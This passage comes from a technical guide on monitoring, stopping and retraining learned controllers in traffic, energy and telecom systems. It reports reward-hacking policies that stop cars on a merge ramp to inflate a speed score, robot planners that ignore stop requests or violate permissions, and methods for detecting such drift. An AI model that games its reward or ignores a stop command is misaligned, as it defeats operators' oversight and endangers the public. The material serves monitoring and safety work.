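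"If unsure, stop and ask" is a sensible rule for one driverless car, but many cars following it at once can block the streets. In an invented example, staff can answer 40 requests a minute and normally receive 10. If an outage raises requests to 60 a minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are stopped and waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front of the queue.

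SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, says that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled and that people had to retrieve them by hand in at least 63 cases. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes. Others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

The power cut caused the traffic failure, which then hindered the response to the power cut. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also affected mobile networks. This matters for cars that depend on remote help. A test that switches off the traffic signals but leaves the phone network running would miss this combination.

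Waymo has since begun giving its cars information about regional power outages so that they can cross junctions with dark traffic lights more decisively, which should reduce the number of requests to remote staff. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company would not say how many remote staff it has per car, so outsiders can't work out how large a spike in requests it could now handle.

### Rules and tests for the whole network

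The inventory of rules should have a separate entry for the feeder, stating that load never exceeds 200 kW and that the distribution company is responsible for this limit. The entry should also list the assumption that at most 30 batteries charge at once. The company can then act when a 31st household applies to connect a battery, before anything overheats. It does not own the batteries or set the price, so it needs agreements with those who do ("Legal duties, standards and accountability" covers shared responsibility). A comparable rule for the taxis would cap the number of cars waiting for an answer.

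Tests of a single controller can't find these failures. A joint test puts many copies of the controller on one simulated network and adds more until a network rule breaks. It should include the controllers already in service, let prices respond where they would in reality, and record the load every minute. The number of copies at which the rule breaks then goes into the inventory as an assumption.

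Varying when controllers respond is often the cheapest fix. In a study that Hirth lists, Jones and colleagues simulated car charging on American feeders. The residential peak rose by 20% when cars began charging as soon as the cheap period started, but fell by 5% when they started at random times.

Random start times only work if the window is long enough, however. If the 50 batteries start at random within a six-hour window and all finish in time, an average of about 29 are charging at once for much of the night. This is so close to the limit of 30 that the number will often exceed it by chance. In an eight-hour window, the average falls to 19 and an overload becomes very unlikely.

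Restricting each controller's choices gives a firmer guarantee. If no battery may charge at more than 2.4 kW, all 50 can start together and the load is 198 kW. Each battery then needs 3.7 hours to fill instead of 2.2, even on nights when most of the others are idle. The guarantee fails if other demand rises or a 51st battery is connected.

### Central or distributed coordination

A central scheduler avoids that waste because it tracks how many batteries are charging. In the Alberta trial, the best evidence for it here, drivers overrode the schedule in fewer than 1% of 5,743 cases. But 20 of the 70 cars under central scheduling left the trial, compared with nine of the 70 on the discount. Nine of those 20 dropped out because of password errors, which the scheduler's frequent connections to the cars made more likely. A central scheduler needs consent, data and a working connection, and a fault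 in it affects every car at once.

Distributed coordination leaves the decisions with each controller and changes what it responds to. In *Price-Coordinated Mean Field Games with State Augmentation for Decentralized Battery Charging* (2026), a price rises when average charging exceeds the grid operator's target and falls when it is below the target. How quickly the price responds matters a great deal. In a simulation by Flath and Gottwalt that Hirth cites, cars responding to a price fixed in advance created a peak about 11 times as high as under a flat rate. Updating the price after every charging decision removed the peak. Belgium's two-minute delay suggests that updating the price this often would be hard with real equipment.

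Samende and colleagues propose a compromise in which the network operator gives each charging company a capacity band, based on past demand and the current state of the network, and pays it to stay between 40% and 70% of its allocation. The company decides which cars charge when. They describe the design but report no measured reduction in the peak. A company could still decide that exceeding its band is worth the lost revenue.

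For a hard limit such as the transformer's, combining central scheduling with a local fallback looks safer. A central scheduler could let batteries charge at 4 kW when there is spare capacity, and each battery could drop to 2.4 kW if it loses contact with the scheduler. A failed connection would then slow the charging without overloading the feeder.

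## Detecting drift in service

The 31st battery in the previous section overloaded a transformer even though no controller had changed. An operator can catch this kind of drift only by taking measurements while the controllers are in service. Five signals are useful, though each misses some kinds of drift: inputs unlike the training data, actions unlike those of a reference policy, shrinking robustness margins, a rising intervention rate, and worse outcomes for particular places or groups.

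### What each signal can miss

Input checks compare recent data with the training data. If the side street at the hypothetical junction never carried more than 450 vehicles an hour in training, a count of 800 stands out on the first busy morning. Heavy traffic on both roads at once may also be new, even when each count is familiar. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) therefore runs separate tests for a shift in the average, a change in the shape of the distribution and unusual combinations. It raises an alarm only when all three detect a change, which reduces false alarms but delays detection and misses any change that only one test can pick up.

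An unfamiliar input may also be harmless. In the hotel's shadow trial, Ali and colleagues found the fans off in 23% of fan-coil unit readings, whereas the earlier data had shown them always on. This clear mismatch doesn't show whether the valve commands are wrong. Input checks also cover only the data the policy receives, so they can't detect an unusual number of pedestrians at a junction if its policy receives no pedestrian data.

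To check a learned policy's actions, the operator gives the same inputs to the policy and to a reference, such as the previous release or the old hand-written program. Ali and colleagues measure how far each proposed valve position is from the one the building's existing system chose. In a replay of sixty days of data, an early version of their nightly learner moved 49 to 90 points away from the existing system's choices, on a scale of 0 to 100. A large distance isn't always bad, since a controller that saves energy has to act differently from the old one. So they also measure what share of the departures of at least five points are in the physically sensible direction, such as opening the valve further when a room is too warm. If the reference has the same fault as the new policy, neither measure will show it.

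Robustness margins are the most direct signal because they come from the specification. If the smallest margin on the 60-second pedestrian rule falls from 8 seconds to 6, then 5, then 3 over four weeks, the operator has a warning before any pedestrian waits more than 60 seconds. But margins don't cover rules that nobody wrote down, and a guard can keep margins high while the policy behind it gets worse.

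The intervention rate reveals drift that the guard's corrections would otherwise mask, but only for the rules the guard enforces. A falling rate can also indicate a problem, because the rate drops to zero if the guard loses its connection and passes every action unchanged.

Breaking outcomes down by place or group can reveal harm that an average hides. Suppose a new release cuts the average wait by one second at each of 19 junctions and adds 15 seconds at the twentieth. The average over all 20 still falls by 0.2 seconds. Outcomes take time to accumulate, however, and they also depend on weather, roadworks and other factors. A district with few sensors may not appear in the data at all. "Stopping, correcting and returning a controller to service" covers how large a disparity should trigger action.

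The table matches the signals to the four cases at the junction:

| Signal | Initial mismatch | Changed policy | Changed network | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar inputs | Only if live data differ from the simulator's | Rarely | Yes | No |
| Actions unlike the reference | Only if the reference is sound | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| Robustness margins | Negative from day one | Yes | Yes | Once someone updates the formula |
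| Intervention rate | High from day one | Yes | Yes | Once someone updates the guard |
| Outcomes by place | Only with measurements from before | Yes | Yes | Only if someone applies the new limit |

An alarm that detects change can't detect a mismatch that was present from the start. If pedestrians at a junction have always waited 130 seconds, the record is steady even if the specification requires a shorter wait. To find such a mismatch, the operator has to compare the first day's measurements with the specification.

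A rule change is also easy to miss. After the city cuts the maximum wait from 90 seconds to 60, the margin for an 80-second wait should drop from 10 seconds to −20, but the calculated margin stays at 10 until somebody updates the formula.

### Why reward alone is a poor monitor

Logging the value of the developers' reward formula and watching for a fall would not reveal reward hacking, because a policy that hacks its reward scores well on it. In the highway-merge experiment of Pan and colleagues, the policies that stopped cars on the ramp would have scored best on a monitor based on mean speed. Monitoring the real goal would work better, although Pan and colleagues point out that in traffic control it may be measurable only occasionally or not at all.

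The reward also doesn't respond to anything its formula leaves out. If the formula covers only vehicle delay, the reward may even improve when a new release lengthens pedestrian waits from 80 seconds to 110. It also won't change when the city changes a rule. *Position* (2026), which argues that deployed controllers should keep learning, notes that what counts as desirable behaviour can change while the environment stays stable. The reward can also fall without any fault in the controller, for example on the evening of a football match.

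A controller that updates itself can change how it scores its own behaviour. *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports a month-long trial of such a controller in an occupied house in Indiana. Each day the controller re-estimated its model of the house and the weights in its objective. The model came to imply that sunshine cools the house, and the weight on heat-pump energy fell to zero, which the researchers could not explain. Most of the values were still changing when the trial ended, so scores from the first and last weeks are not comparable.

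The energy figures showed no sign of a problem. After adjusting for weather, Mulayim and colleagues found that the controller used 20.9% less energy than a constant thermostat setting. Much of that saving came from keeping the house cooler, and it fell to 8.0% when they also adjusted for indoor temperature. The house averaged 18.3°C, while the occupants' preferred settings averaged 19.5°C.

The occupants reported discomfort three times. Two of those times, the house was at 18°C, exactly the setting they had requested for that hour, so the margin on a temperature rule would also have looked fine, and only a complaint form revealed the problem. This was one house for one month, but the result is a good reason to give people an easy way to report problems and to count the reports as a signal.

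Logging the reward is still worthwhile if the operator records each term separately, since a shift from one term to another may show up before the total changes.

### A CUSUM alarm for the intervention rate

A daily intervention rate goes up and down by chance. A simple threshold has to sit well above the normal range to avoid constant alarms, and then it misses a small but lasting rise. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, handles this by adding up the excess from day to day:

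S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

Here x(t) is today's rate, m is the normal rate, and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. S starts at zero and never goes below it, so a run of good days can't hide a later problem. The alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h.

Take a normal rate of 1.6%, which is the figure for ordinary westbound gantries in "A deployed case: variable speed limits on Interstate 24". Suppose that the daily rate has a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, explains that the best k is half the shift the chart should detect. For a shift of one standard deviation, k is therefore 0.55. Set h at five standard deviations, or 5.5. If the rate rises and then stays constant, S grows like this:

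| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady 3.8% | 1.65 | 3.30 | 4.95 | **6.60** | | |
| Steady 2.7% | 0.55 | 1.10 | 1.65 | 2.20 | 5.50 | **6.05** |

A rate of 3.8% raises the alarm on day 4. A rate of 2.7% reaches the limit on day 10 and exceeds it on day 11. A simple threshold set three standard deviations above normal would be 4.9%, which neither rate would reach.

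**False alarms and delay.** According to SAS, a statistics software company, operators usually choose h and k to give a long average time to an alarm when nothing has changed and a short one after a real shift. If the daily rates are independent and normally distributed, the settings above give a false alarm about every 940 days. Lowering h to 4.4 would catch the smaller shift about two days sooner, on average, but would give a false alarm about every 340 days. With a separate chart for each of 67 gantries, even the higher h would produce a false alarm on at least one of them about every two weeks.

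After a new release, the operator may want a more sensitive chart for a while. JMP, another maker of statistics software, describes a "head start", in which S starts above zero. If S starts at half of h, the steady 2.7% raises the alarm on day 6 instead of day 11.

Interventions cluster in time, because roadworks last for weeks and one traffic jam can cause hundreds of interventions within an hour. If a system makes 50,000 decisions a day and the operator treats them as independent, the calculated standard deviation is about 0.06 points instead of 1.1, and a chart based on that figure would trigger alarms almost constantly. The operator should instead estimate the standard deviation from the variation between whole days.

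Even daily rates may be correlated. If about half of each day's deviation carries over to the next, a rough calculation gives a false alarm every month or two instead of every two and a half years. *Distribution-free cumulative sum control charts using bootstrap-based control limits* (2009) describes the common remedy of predicting each value from the previous ones and charting only the prediction error. It also shows that skewed data change the actual false-alarm rate, which matters here because an intervention rate can jump upwards but can't fall below zero.

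*Nonparametric monitoring of sunspot number observations* (2021) uses a method that needs no formula for the data. The method draws blocks of consecutive observations from a normal period, joins them into many artificial records, and adjusts h until false alarms are as rare as intended. Each block preserves the correlation between its observations. This works only if the normal period was in fact normal, because any drift already present becomes part of the baseline. The operator also should not let m follow the recent average automatically, because a slow enough drift would then shift the baseline.

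**Peak hours.** The intervention rate on those westbound gantries was 7.0% at peak times. If the peak lasts four hours a day and its rate rises by half, to 10.5%, the all-day rate rises by only 0.58 points. That is 0.03 more than the allowance k, so S takes more than five months to reach the limit. A separate chart for peak hours, with a normal rate of 7.0%, an assumed standard deviation of 2 points and the same proportions for k and h, would raise the alarm on day 5. Weekends and school holidays may need their own baselines for the same reason.

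### Comparing policies by their actions

Pan and colleagues tested whether a program could spot a reward-hacking policy from its actions, without measuring the real goal. This is 2022 work, and they offered it as a starting point. The program has a trusted policy that people have checked, and compares an unknown policy with it:

1. Run the unknown policy in the simulator, five times for the traffic tests.
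2. Every ten steps, take the situation it has reached and work out how likely each policy is to choose each action.
3. Measure the distance between the two sets of probabilities, from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they don't overlap.
4. Score the policy by the average distance over the run, or by the range from the smallest distance to the largest.

The results are the probability that a randomly chosen problematic policy scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. Scoring policies at random would give 50%.

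| Test | Policies | Problematic | Average distance | Range of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge, badly weighted reward | 10 | 7 | 81.0% | 76.2% |
| Merge, speed measured only near the merge | 16 | 9 | 74.6% | 57.1% |
| Merge, mean speed instead of commute time | 23 | 7 | 55.4% | 71.4% |
| Bottleneck, badly weighted reward | 12 | 9 | 88.9% | 74.1% |
| Pandemic rules, political cost ignored | 13 | 6 | 59.5% | 88.1% |

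Neither score is reliable in every case. The average distance was barely better than chance for the policies that parked cars on the ramp, and the range did badly when the reward measured speed only near the merge. In the table, a third version with a different distance formula never did better than the average distance.

The samples are also very small. The first row covers seven problematic policies and three acceptable ones, so 81.0% means the program ranked 17 of 21 pairs correctly. And ranking is easier than the operator's real task, which is to choose a threshold for a single policy without knowing how many bad ones to expect.

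*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a more recent study of monitors that predict when a robot will fail, also found no method that was best everywhere. A monitor that kept learning ranked failures better than a frozen one on four of five simulated test suites. Because a monitor can lose accuracy after the robot's policy or task changes, an operator who installs a new release should check the monitor again along with the controller.

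### Drift detection in a telecom network

*OpenTwin* (Zhang, Hossen and colleagues, 2026) tested a drift detector for mobile networks, where programs from outside suppliers can change a base station's settings within a second. One such program puts idle cells to sleep to save energy. The system maintains a digital twin, a simulation continually adjusted to match measurements from the real network. Before an action takes effect, a fast model predicts its plausible results, and the system blocks the action if any of them is unsafe.

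Those predictions are useful only while the twin resembles the network, so the detector monitors the percentage gap between the two. It converts each gap into z, the number of standard deviations above normal, and multiplies a running total E by

exp(δz − δ²/2)

where δ is the size of shift it is looking for. With δ = 1, a normal reading (z = 0) multiplies E by 0.61 and a high one (z = 2) multiplies it by 4.5. E starts at 1, so five high readings in a row take it past 1,000, where the detector raises the alarm. The actual detector averages over several values of δ, because nobody knows the size of the shift beforehand.

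A CUSUM chart that runs for long enough will give a false alarm. This detector has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever giving one between two resets, however often anyone checks it, provided that large upward jumps are rare while nothing has changed.

The difference matters in control rooms, where staff look at the same screen all day. Zhang and colleagues simulated 5,000 readings without drift and set each method's false-alarm limit at 5%. A standard significance test gave a false alarm in 4.8% of runs when they applied it once at the end, but in 51.2% when they applied it after every reading. The new detector, also applied after every reading, did so in 2.3%. In further simulations with a stricter limit of 1 in 1,000, the detector needed an average of 2.5 readings to find a shift of three standard deviations and 69 to find one of half a standard deviation.

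They then ran the system on a complete 5G software network in which only the radio signals were simulated. They did 20 ten-minute runs with one reading per second, and eight of the runs included a planned change in traffic. The detector caught five of the eight changes one reading after they began, and it also caught a traffic source that had failed by accident.

It raised no alarm for the other three changes. One came while the twin was already being rebuilt after an earlier alarm. For the other two, the twin's continuous calibration adjusted to the new traffic before the gap grew large enough to trigger an alarm. Adjusting this way is good for a digital twin, but an operator looking for drift would have missed two real changes in the network. A monitor built on a model that keeps adapting should therefore record how much the model has adapted, as well as the remaining error.

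OpenTwin's detector also covers only some of the junction's four cases. It could detect new housing but not a shorter waiting limit, or a policy that chooses worse actions if the twin predicts their effects correctly. The tests used simulations and laboratory equipment, not a network with paying customers.

### Warnings before a rule breaks

A monitor can also forecast the robustness margin and warn the operator early. Conformal prediction is a way to attach an error allowance to such a forecast, based on how wrong earlier forecasts were. At the junction it might work like this:

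1. A forecaster predicts the smallest pedestrian margin over the next half hour.
2. The operator looks at several hundred past forecasts and finds that 90% of them overestimated the margin by at most 5 seconds.
3. A forecast of 8 seconds then means a margin of at least 3 seconds, with 90% confidence.
4. A forecast of 4 seconds means that the margin could be −1, so the monitor gives a warning.

*Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) uses a negative worst case in this way to trigger a safety override.

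The 90% guarantee assumes that the next half hour will resemble past ones, and drift breaks that assumption. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications*, handle drift by assuming a limit on how far conditions have moved. Suppose that no event's probability has changed by more than 5 percentage points. An allowance that covered 95% of past errors must then cover at least 90% of new ones. If that allowance is 9 seconds, even a forecast of 8 seconds produces a warning. If probabilities may have changed by 10 points or more, no allowance based on past errors can guarantee 90%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the true limit is often unknown and that in practice it serves as an adjustable setting, so the guarantee depends on the operator guessing a limit large enough to cover the actual change.

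*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead gives more weight to past cases that resemble current conditions. This requires some data from the new conditions, which an operator doesn't have immediately after a change.

OpenTwin widens its allowance after each miss and narrows it slightly after each success. When errors grew larger than any in the calibration data, the adjusted allowance still covered 87.8% of outcomes, close to the 90% target, while a fixed one covered 74.6%. In simulated runs of only 27 to 35 decisions, coverage after a change was about 85%, because the allowance didn't have time to widen enough. The method is therefore better suited to a junction where decisions are made every few seconds than to a plant where they are made once a day.

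### From alarm to cause

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the same symptom can have several causes. In OpenTwin's simulations, a search over eleven settings improved the match to the network's measurements, but moved only about four settings towards their true values and the rest away from them. A model can therefore fit the data well and still identify the wrong cause.

Zuniga and colleagues tested how well software can find where drift began. They inserted one fault into each of 1,918 recorded household tasks, such as fetching an object, carried out by a simulated robot. The fault could be a moved object, a wrong observation, a bad decision, a new rule or a human takeover. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 that count every category equally and penalise both missed cases and false ones:

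| Software had to identify | Random guess | Simple linear model | Best neural network overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of 5 layers the fault affected | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Which of 4 parties was responsible | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Which of 10 mechanisms caused it | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The simple model did almost as well as the neural network, so an operator could start with a simple one. Finding when the fault began was harder. One data field had accidentally revealed the answer, and a network given that field found the exact step in 98% of cases. After the researchers removed the field, the same type of network found the exact step in 22% of cases. The network with the smallest average timing error came within three steps in 67% of cases.

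Most of the errors about layers came from confusing a change in the world with a faulty observation. In either case, the robot reaches for an object that isn't there. Control-room staff face the same difficulty when a detector reports a long queue, since the detector may be broken. The software almost always recognised new rules and human takeovers, probably because the records included the rules in force and who was acting.

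These were household tasks with one clean fault each, and real drift is often gradual or has several causes. Still, the results support checking the sensors first and keeping dated records of everything else. For the junction, a sensible order is:

1. **Sensor.** Compare the detector with a camera or a manual count. A bad reading can trigger all five signals. Check the outputs too. In the hotel system, tests found 78 of 104 units with the status "active" although the software was sending no command, and Zhang and colleagues found a base station that acknowledged a command without carrying it out.
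2. **Network.** Compare current measurements with the assumptions in the inventory of rules, such as the limit of 400 vehicles an hour on the side street.
3. **Policy release.** Check whether the change began with a new release, and run the old and new policies on the same recorded inputs. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiedGovBench*, propose counting the rule mismatches that follow each upgrade of a robot, which would work equally well here.
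4. **Rule change.** Recalculate last month's margins with both the old formula and the new one. If the waits are the same and only the margins differ, the rule has changed and the controller has not.
5. **Human action.** Look for manual overrides, a temporary signal plan that nobody cancelled, or a guard setting that someone altered during maintenance.

Replaying the inputs in step 3 can separate a new policy from a changed network. Suppose the intervention rate has risen from 1.6% in May to 3.8% in September, and a new release went in between. The operator runs each release on each month's inputs and counts how often the guard would have intervened:

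| | May inputs | September inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Old release | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| New release | 3.7% | 3.8% |

The new release caused the increase, because it raises the rate on both months' data. If the old release had scored 3.7% on the September inputs and the new one 1.7% on the May inputs, the cause would be the traffic. The replay has the same weakness as shadow mode, because the September queues formed under the new policy, not the old one.

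The operator should finish the list even after finding one cause, since a supplier may well release a new policy because the traffic has changed. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) automates part of this work. It turns several monitoring signals into probabilities for different types of drift, then checks a few recent cases to estimate the current risk.

If all five checks find nothing, the alarm may be false, and the operator can reset S to zero and keep watching. With the settings used earlier and independent daily rates, the chance of another false alarm within the next 30 days is about 3%, so a second alarm in that period warrants a much longer search.

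## Stopping, correcting and returning a controller to service

Finding the cause of an alarm can take days, and the controller keeps running the junction in the meantime. The operator therefore has to decide what to do with the controller before anyone knows what went wrong.

### Deciding whether to stop

The decision is easier if the operator has already written down what justifies a stop. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is voluntary guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its counterparts in six other countries, covering the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA advises owners to set thresholds for returning to control without AI, but leaves the numbers to them. For the hypothetical junction, the list might be:

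| What staff find | First response |
|---|---|
| Pedestrians wait longer than the hard limit despite the guard | Switch to the fallback controller at once |
| Waits stay within the limit, but the intervention rate has set off an alarm | Freeze updates and put back the previous release, if it meets today's rules |
| Waits grow in one district, within the limit | Keep running, freeze updates and tell the rule's owner that day |
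| Only the inputs are unfamiliar | Keep running with a narrower range of green times |

Stopping the controller at every alarm would be a mistake. The 67 gantry charts in the previous section would give a false alarm about every two weeks, and CISA warns that false alarms cause needless downtime and distract staff.

The stop command shouldn't depend on the policy either. In simulated household tasks, Qin and colleagues interrupted four robot planners with human requests, such as an order to stop. Over 25 runs each, two planners detected none of the requests, one detected 56%, and the one with added rule checks detected them all. A switch between the controller and the equipment works even if the policy doesn't detect the stop command.

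### Handing over without a jolt

A fallback controller whose first output is wrong can disturb the equipment more than the fault did. Suppose staff stop a learned controller while it is holding a cooling valve 70% open, and a PID loop takes over. The loop's response to the present error contributes 20 percentage points to its command. If its integral term, which accumulates past error, starts at zero, the valve drops from 70% to 20% in one step. The software can prevent this by setting the integral term to 50 points before the loop takes over, so that the first command is 20 + 50 = 70% and the valve moves gradually from there.

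At the junction, the controller should finish the current green, yellow and all-red periods, then enter the fixed-time plan at the matching point in its cycle. Button presses also have to carry over, so that someone who has already waited 50 seconds doesn't have to start the wait again.

An operator with many controllers should also stagger the handovers, so that thermostats, for example, don't fall into step.

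### When stopping is dangerous

In hour 3 of the battery example from "Limiting a controller's actions while it runs", the feeder stays within its limit only if the battery supplies 40 kW. If stopping the controller leaves the battery idle, the feeder overloads. The same stop would have been harmless two hours earlier. The fallback here has to keep discharging the battery, so the operator needs to specify what takes over as well as what stops.

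Stopping a controller can also be dangerous if its fallback is outdated. Suppose a faulty policy makes pedestrians wait 110 seconds, longer than promised, but the fixed-time plan predates the new housing and would let the side-street queue reach the tram tracks. Because a car on the tracks could cause a collision, it may be safer to keep the faulty policy under a tighter guard until traffic eases. The operator should retest the fallback whenever the network or the rules change, to avoid facing this choice during an incident.

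Sometimes the only fallback is a person, and CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails. CISA recommends written procedures and training in how to check AI outputs against other evidence, such as a separate sensor or what staff can see and hear.

Staff also need practice to stay skilled, and ordinary rotas provide less than they seem to. If staff run the junction by hand for an hour each month and twelve people share the rota, each person gets about one hour a year. Running the fallback for a full day each month would also show whether it still works and give the operator fresh data to compare with the learned controller.

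### Who may order a stop

Duty engineers are the obvious people to stop a controller that is about to cause an accident. They may be less likely to stop one that keeps traffic moving at the expense of a particular group. Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, proposes three levels of authority:

| Level | Who decides | Grounds | Longest duration |
|---|---|---|---|
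| 1 | Duty engineers | Immediate risk to safety or to the system | 4 hours |
| 2 | A designated city official | Fairness, accessibility or service quality is past an agreed threshold | 72 hours |
| 3 | A standing civic board with community members | Serious, persistent or systemic effects | 30 days |

Any resident can request an override, but at levels 2 and 3 only the official or the board can order one. Every override must switch control to a fallback that the operator has already validated, and must be followed by a public notice and a report.

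One of the triggers is the disparity ratio:

D = (harm to the group ÷ its baseline) / (harm to everyone else ÷ their baseline)

In a power shortage, the harm is the energy customers needed but did not receive, and the baseline is their demand. A ratio of 1 means that both groups lost the same share of their demand. Mushkani uses 1.2 as an example threshold and leaves the actual value to local deliberation.

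The first of three simulations covers a day of electricity shortage. The protected group consists of customers with medical or accessibility needs.

| | Total unserved energy | Protected group | Everyone else | Disparity ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 76.51 MWh | 49.72 MWh | 26.78 MWh | 5.61 |
| With override | 76.51 MWh | 14.22 MWh | 62.29 MWh | 0.69 |

The override moved about 35.5 MWh of cuts from the protected group to other customers without reducing the total. The ratios imply that the protected group accounts for about a quarter of demand, so an equal share of the cuts would have been about 19 MWh. With the override it lost less than that, and other customers lost about 1.45 times as much as the protected group per unit of demand. This may well be right for people who depend on medical equipment. But the ratio protects only designated groups, so a poor district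 among the other customers could be cut heavily without triggering anything.

In the second simulation, a community centre turned its heating down at 20:00 although older people stayed until 22:00. An override prevented two hours of discomfort for them and used 77 kWh more, about 1% of the building's energy. The third simulation covered a grid of 16 junctions. The median pedestrian wait fell from 90.4 to 55.9 seconds and buses ran at more regular intervals, but average vehicle delay rose from 48.2 to 54.2 seconds.

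All the data are synthetic, and Mushkani presents the results as relative effects, not forecasts for any city. The original grid controller's cost weights disadvantaged the protected group by design, so the 5.61 is not evidence of how unfair real controllers are. City staff and community organisations helped choose the monitors and rehearsed the procedure, but no official or board made decisions in the simulations. The simulations therefore show what the fallbacks do, but not whether people would use these powers well.

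A ratio alone is also a poor trigger because it doesn't measure the size of the losses. If the protected group loses 0.2% of its demand and everyone else loses 0.1%, the ratio is 2 although hardly anyone notices, whereas much larger losses of 11% and 10% give a ratio of 1.1. An operator should require both a minimum amount of harm and a ratio above a threshold, with the threshold set above the ratio's normal variation before the controller was installed. The operator should also have a separate trigger for severe harm to everyone.

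The power to stop a controller can be misused. A neighbourhood might press for holds to keep traffic off its streets, or a rival supplier might encourage complaints. Mushkani mentions strategic overrides as a risk, but the proposal sets no limit on renewals, so a board could turn a 30-day hold into a permanent ban by renewing it repeatedly. Requiring new evidence for each renewal would help. The rule about validated fallbacks also limits the damage, because even a malicious override can only switch the network to a plan that has passed its tests.

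A time limit on engineers' authority to stop a controller can also let it restart too soon. If they stop it at midnight and haven't found the fault when their authority expires at 4 a.m., the controller should not restart automatically. The decision should pass to the city official, who needs to be reachable at that hour.

### Preserving records and choosing the correction

Staff should copy the records before they restart or retrain anything. In the hotel cooling system, for example, the next nightly learning run could replace the policy that caused the alarm. The copy should include that policy, the guard settings, the rules in force, the raw sensor data, and the proposed and executed actions. CISA also recommends logging the AI's commands under its own identity, so that investigators can distinguish them from those of staff and other machines.

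The checks in "Detecting drift in service" should then point to a cause, which determines both the correction and how much testing the operator has to repeat:

| Cause | Correction | Testing resumes at |
|---|---|---|
| Broken sensor | Repair it and keep its bad readings out of the training data | Shadow mode |
| Changed network | Update the assumptions in the rule inventory, then retrain or restrict the controller | Simulation |
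| Bad release | Put back the previous release | Shadow mode, with current data |
| Changed rule | Update the monitor, guard and fallback, then retrain | Simulation |
| Human action | Undo the setting and record why someone changed it | Limited live trial |

Restoring an old release is quick, but the release passed its tests under earlier traffic and rules, so it may fail today's tests. In an emergency, the operator may have to use it before the shadow test is complete, with staff monitoring the controller.

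Mushkani's template for post-incident reviews covers organisational causes as well as technical ones. At the junction, the technical cause of the 110-second waits was retraining on summer data. The organisational cause may be that nobody was responsible for checking which months the data covered. Unless someone is given that job, the fault could recur next September.

### Why retraining counts as a new release

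Retraining can remove good behaviour that nobody meant to change. Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026) demonstrate this in *SafeAdapt*, using a small simulation where a character must cross a frozen lake without falling into holes. They moved the holes, retrained the policy and tested it again on the old layout. The policy had lost good behaviour there, even though its inputs included which layout it was on.

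| Retraining method | Reached the goal on the new layout | Safe choices at dangerous squares, old layout | Safe runs, old layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 100% | 88% | 10% |
| Penalty for changing numbers that mattered before | 100% | 94% | 60% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without restrictions, a policy that had been completely safe on the old layout became unsafe in nine out of ten runs. It still chose correctly at most of the dangerous squares, but one bad choice on the usual route is enough to make a run unsafe.

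SafeAdapt calculates how far each of the neural network's parameters can move before the policy might make an unsafe choice in any situation on a list of dangerous ones. After every training update, it clips the parameters to that range. This guarantees that the policy keeps the old rules, but it requires the list to be complete. Compiling a complete list is feasible when the situations are squares in a grid world and much harder when they are voltages on a feeder. The clipping also preserves the old rules when the operator wants to change them.

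In a second test, the character had to collect apples and avoid poisoned ones. After unrestricted retraining, every run on the old layout was safe, but the runs happened not to reach the 7% of dangerous situations in which the policy made unsafe choices. An operator who tested a retrained controller only by replaying ordinary days could approve one with the same kind of fault.

A regression check looks for rules that the old release kept and the new one breaks. Suppose the operator runs both releases on the same 10,000 simulated button presses, with the guard switched off so that it can't hide a policy's mistakes, and counts waits of more than 60 seconds:

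| | Presses | Late under old release | Late under new release | Late only under old | Late only under new |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School closing time | 400 | 2 | 14 | 0 | 12 |
| Rest of the day | 9,600 | 46 | 6 | 40 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 48 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The new release breaks the rule less than half as often overall, but seven times as often when children are leaving school. If the two releases were equally good at that hour, the chance that all 12 differences would favor the old one is 1 in 2¹², or 1 in 4,096. Presses on the same afternoon aren't fully independent, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than this suggests. The operator should send this release back, then make the same comparison for every other rule in the inventory.

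Upgrading another component can also cause problems. When Qin and colleagues changed a simulated robot's capabilities or permissions mid-task, a planner designed only to finish tasks detected 40% of the changes and violated the new permissions in half of the cases. A planner that also checked rules detected every change and never violated the permissions, but it finished 80% of its tasks rather than all of them.

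### Returning in stages

After the correction, the controller goes back through the stages in "Testing a controller before it operates equipment", starting at the point listed in the table of causes. While the fallback controls the traffic signals, acceptable pedestrian waits show only that the fallback works. The operator has to use the learned controller's own results in simulation and shadow mode to decide whether to return it to service. Otherwise, it may return with the same fault.

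The live trial can start in quiet hours, with staff watching and a more sensitive alarm, and should leave the hour in which the fault appeared until last. If the fault appeared at school closing time, the operator needs to test the controller at that time on a school day. If it appeared in snow, the operator may have to keep the controller out of service in snow until next winter.

### Changing a rule

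Sometimes the investigation shows that the controller behaves sensibly and the rule is wrong. The team that runs the controller should not be able to make the alarm go away by editing the rule. A safer procedure is:

1. The rule's owner records the old wording, the new wording, the reason and the date on which the change takes effect.
2. Engineers recalculate past margins under both versions and check the new rule for conflicts with the others.
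3. Somebody who gains nothing from the change approves it.
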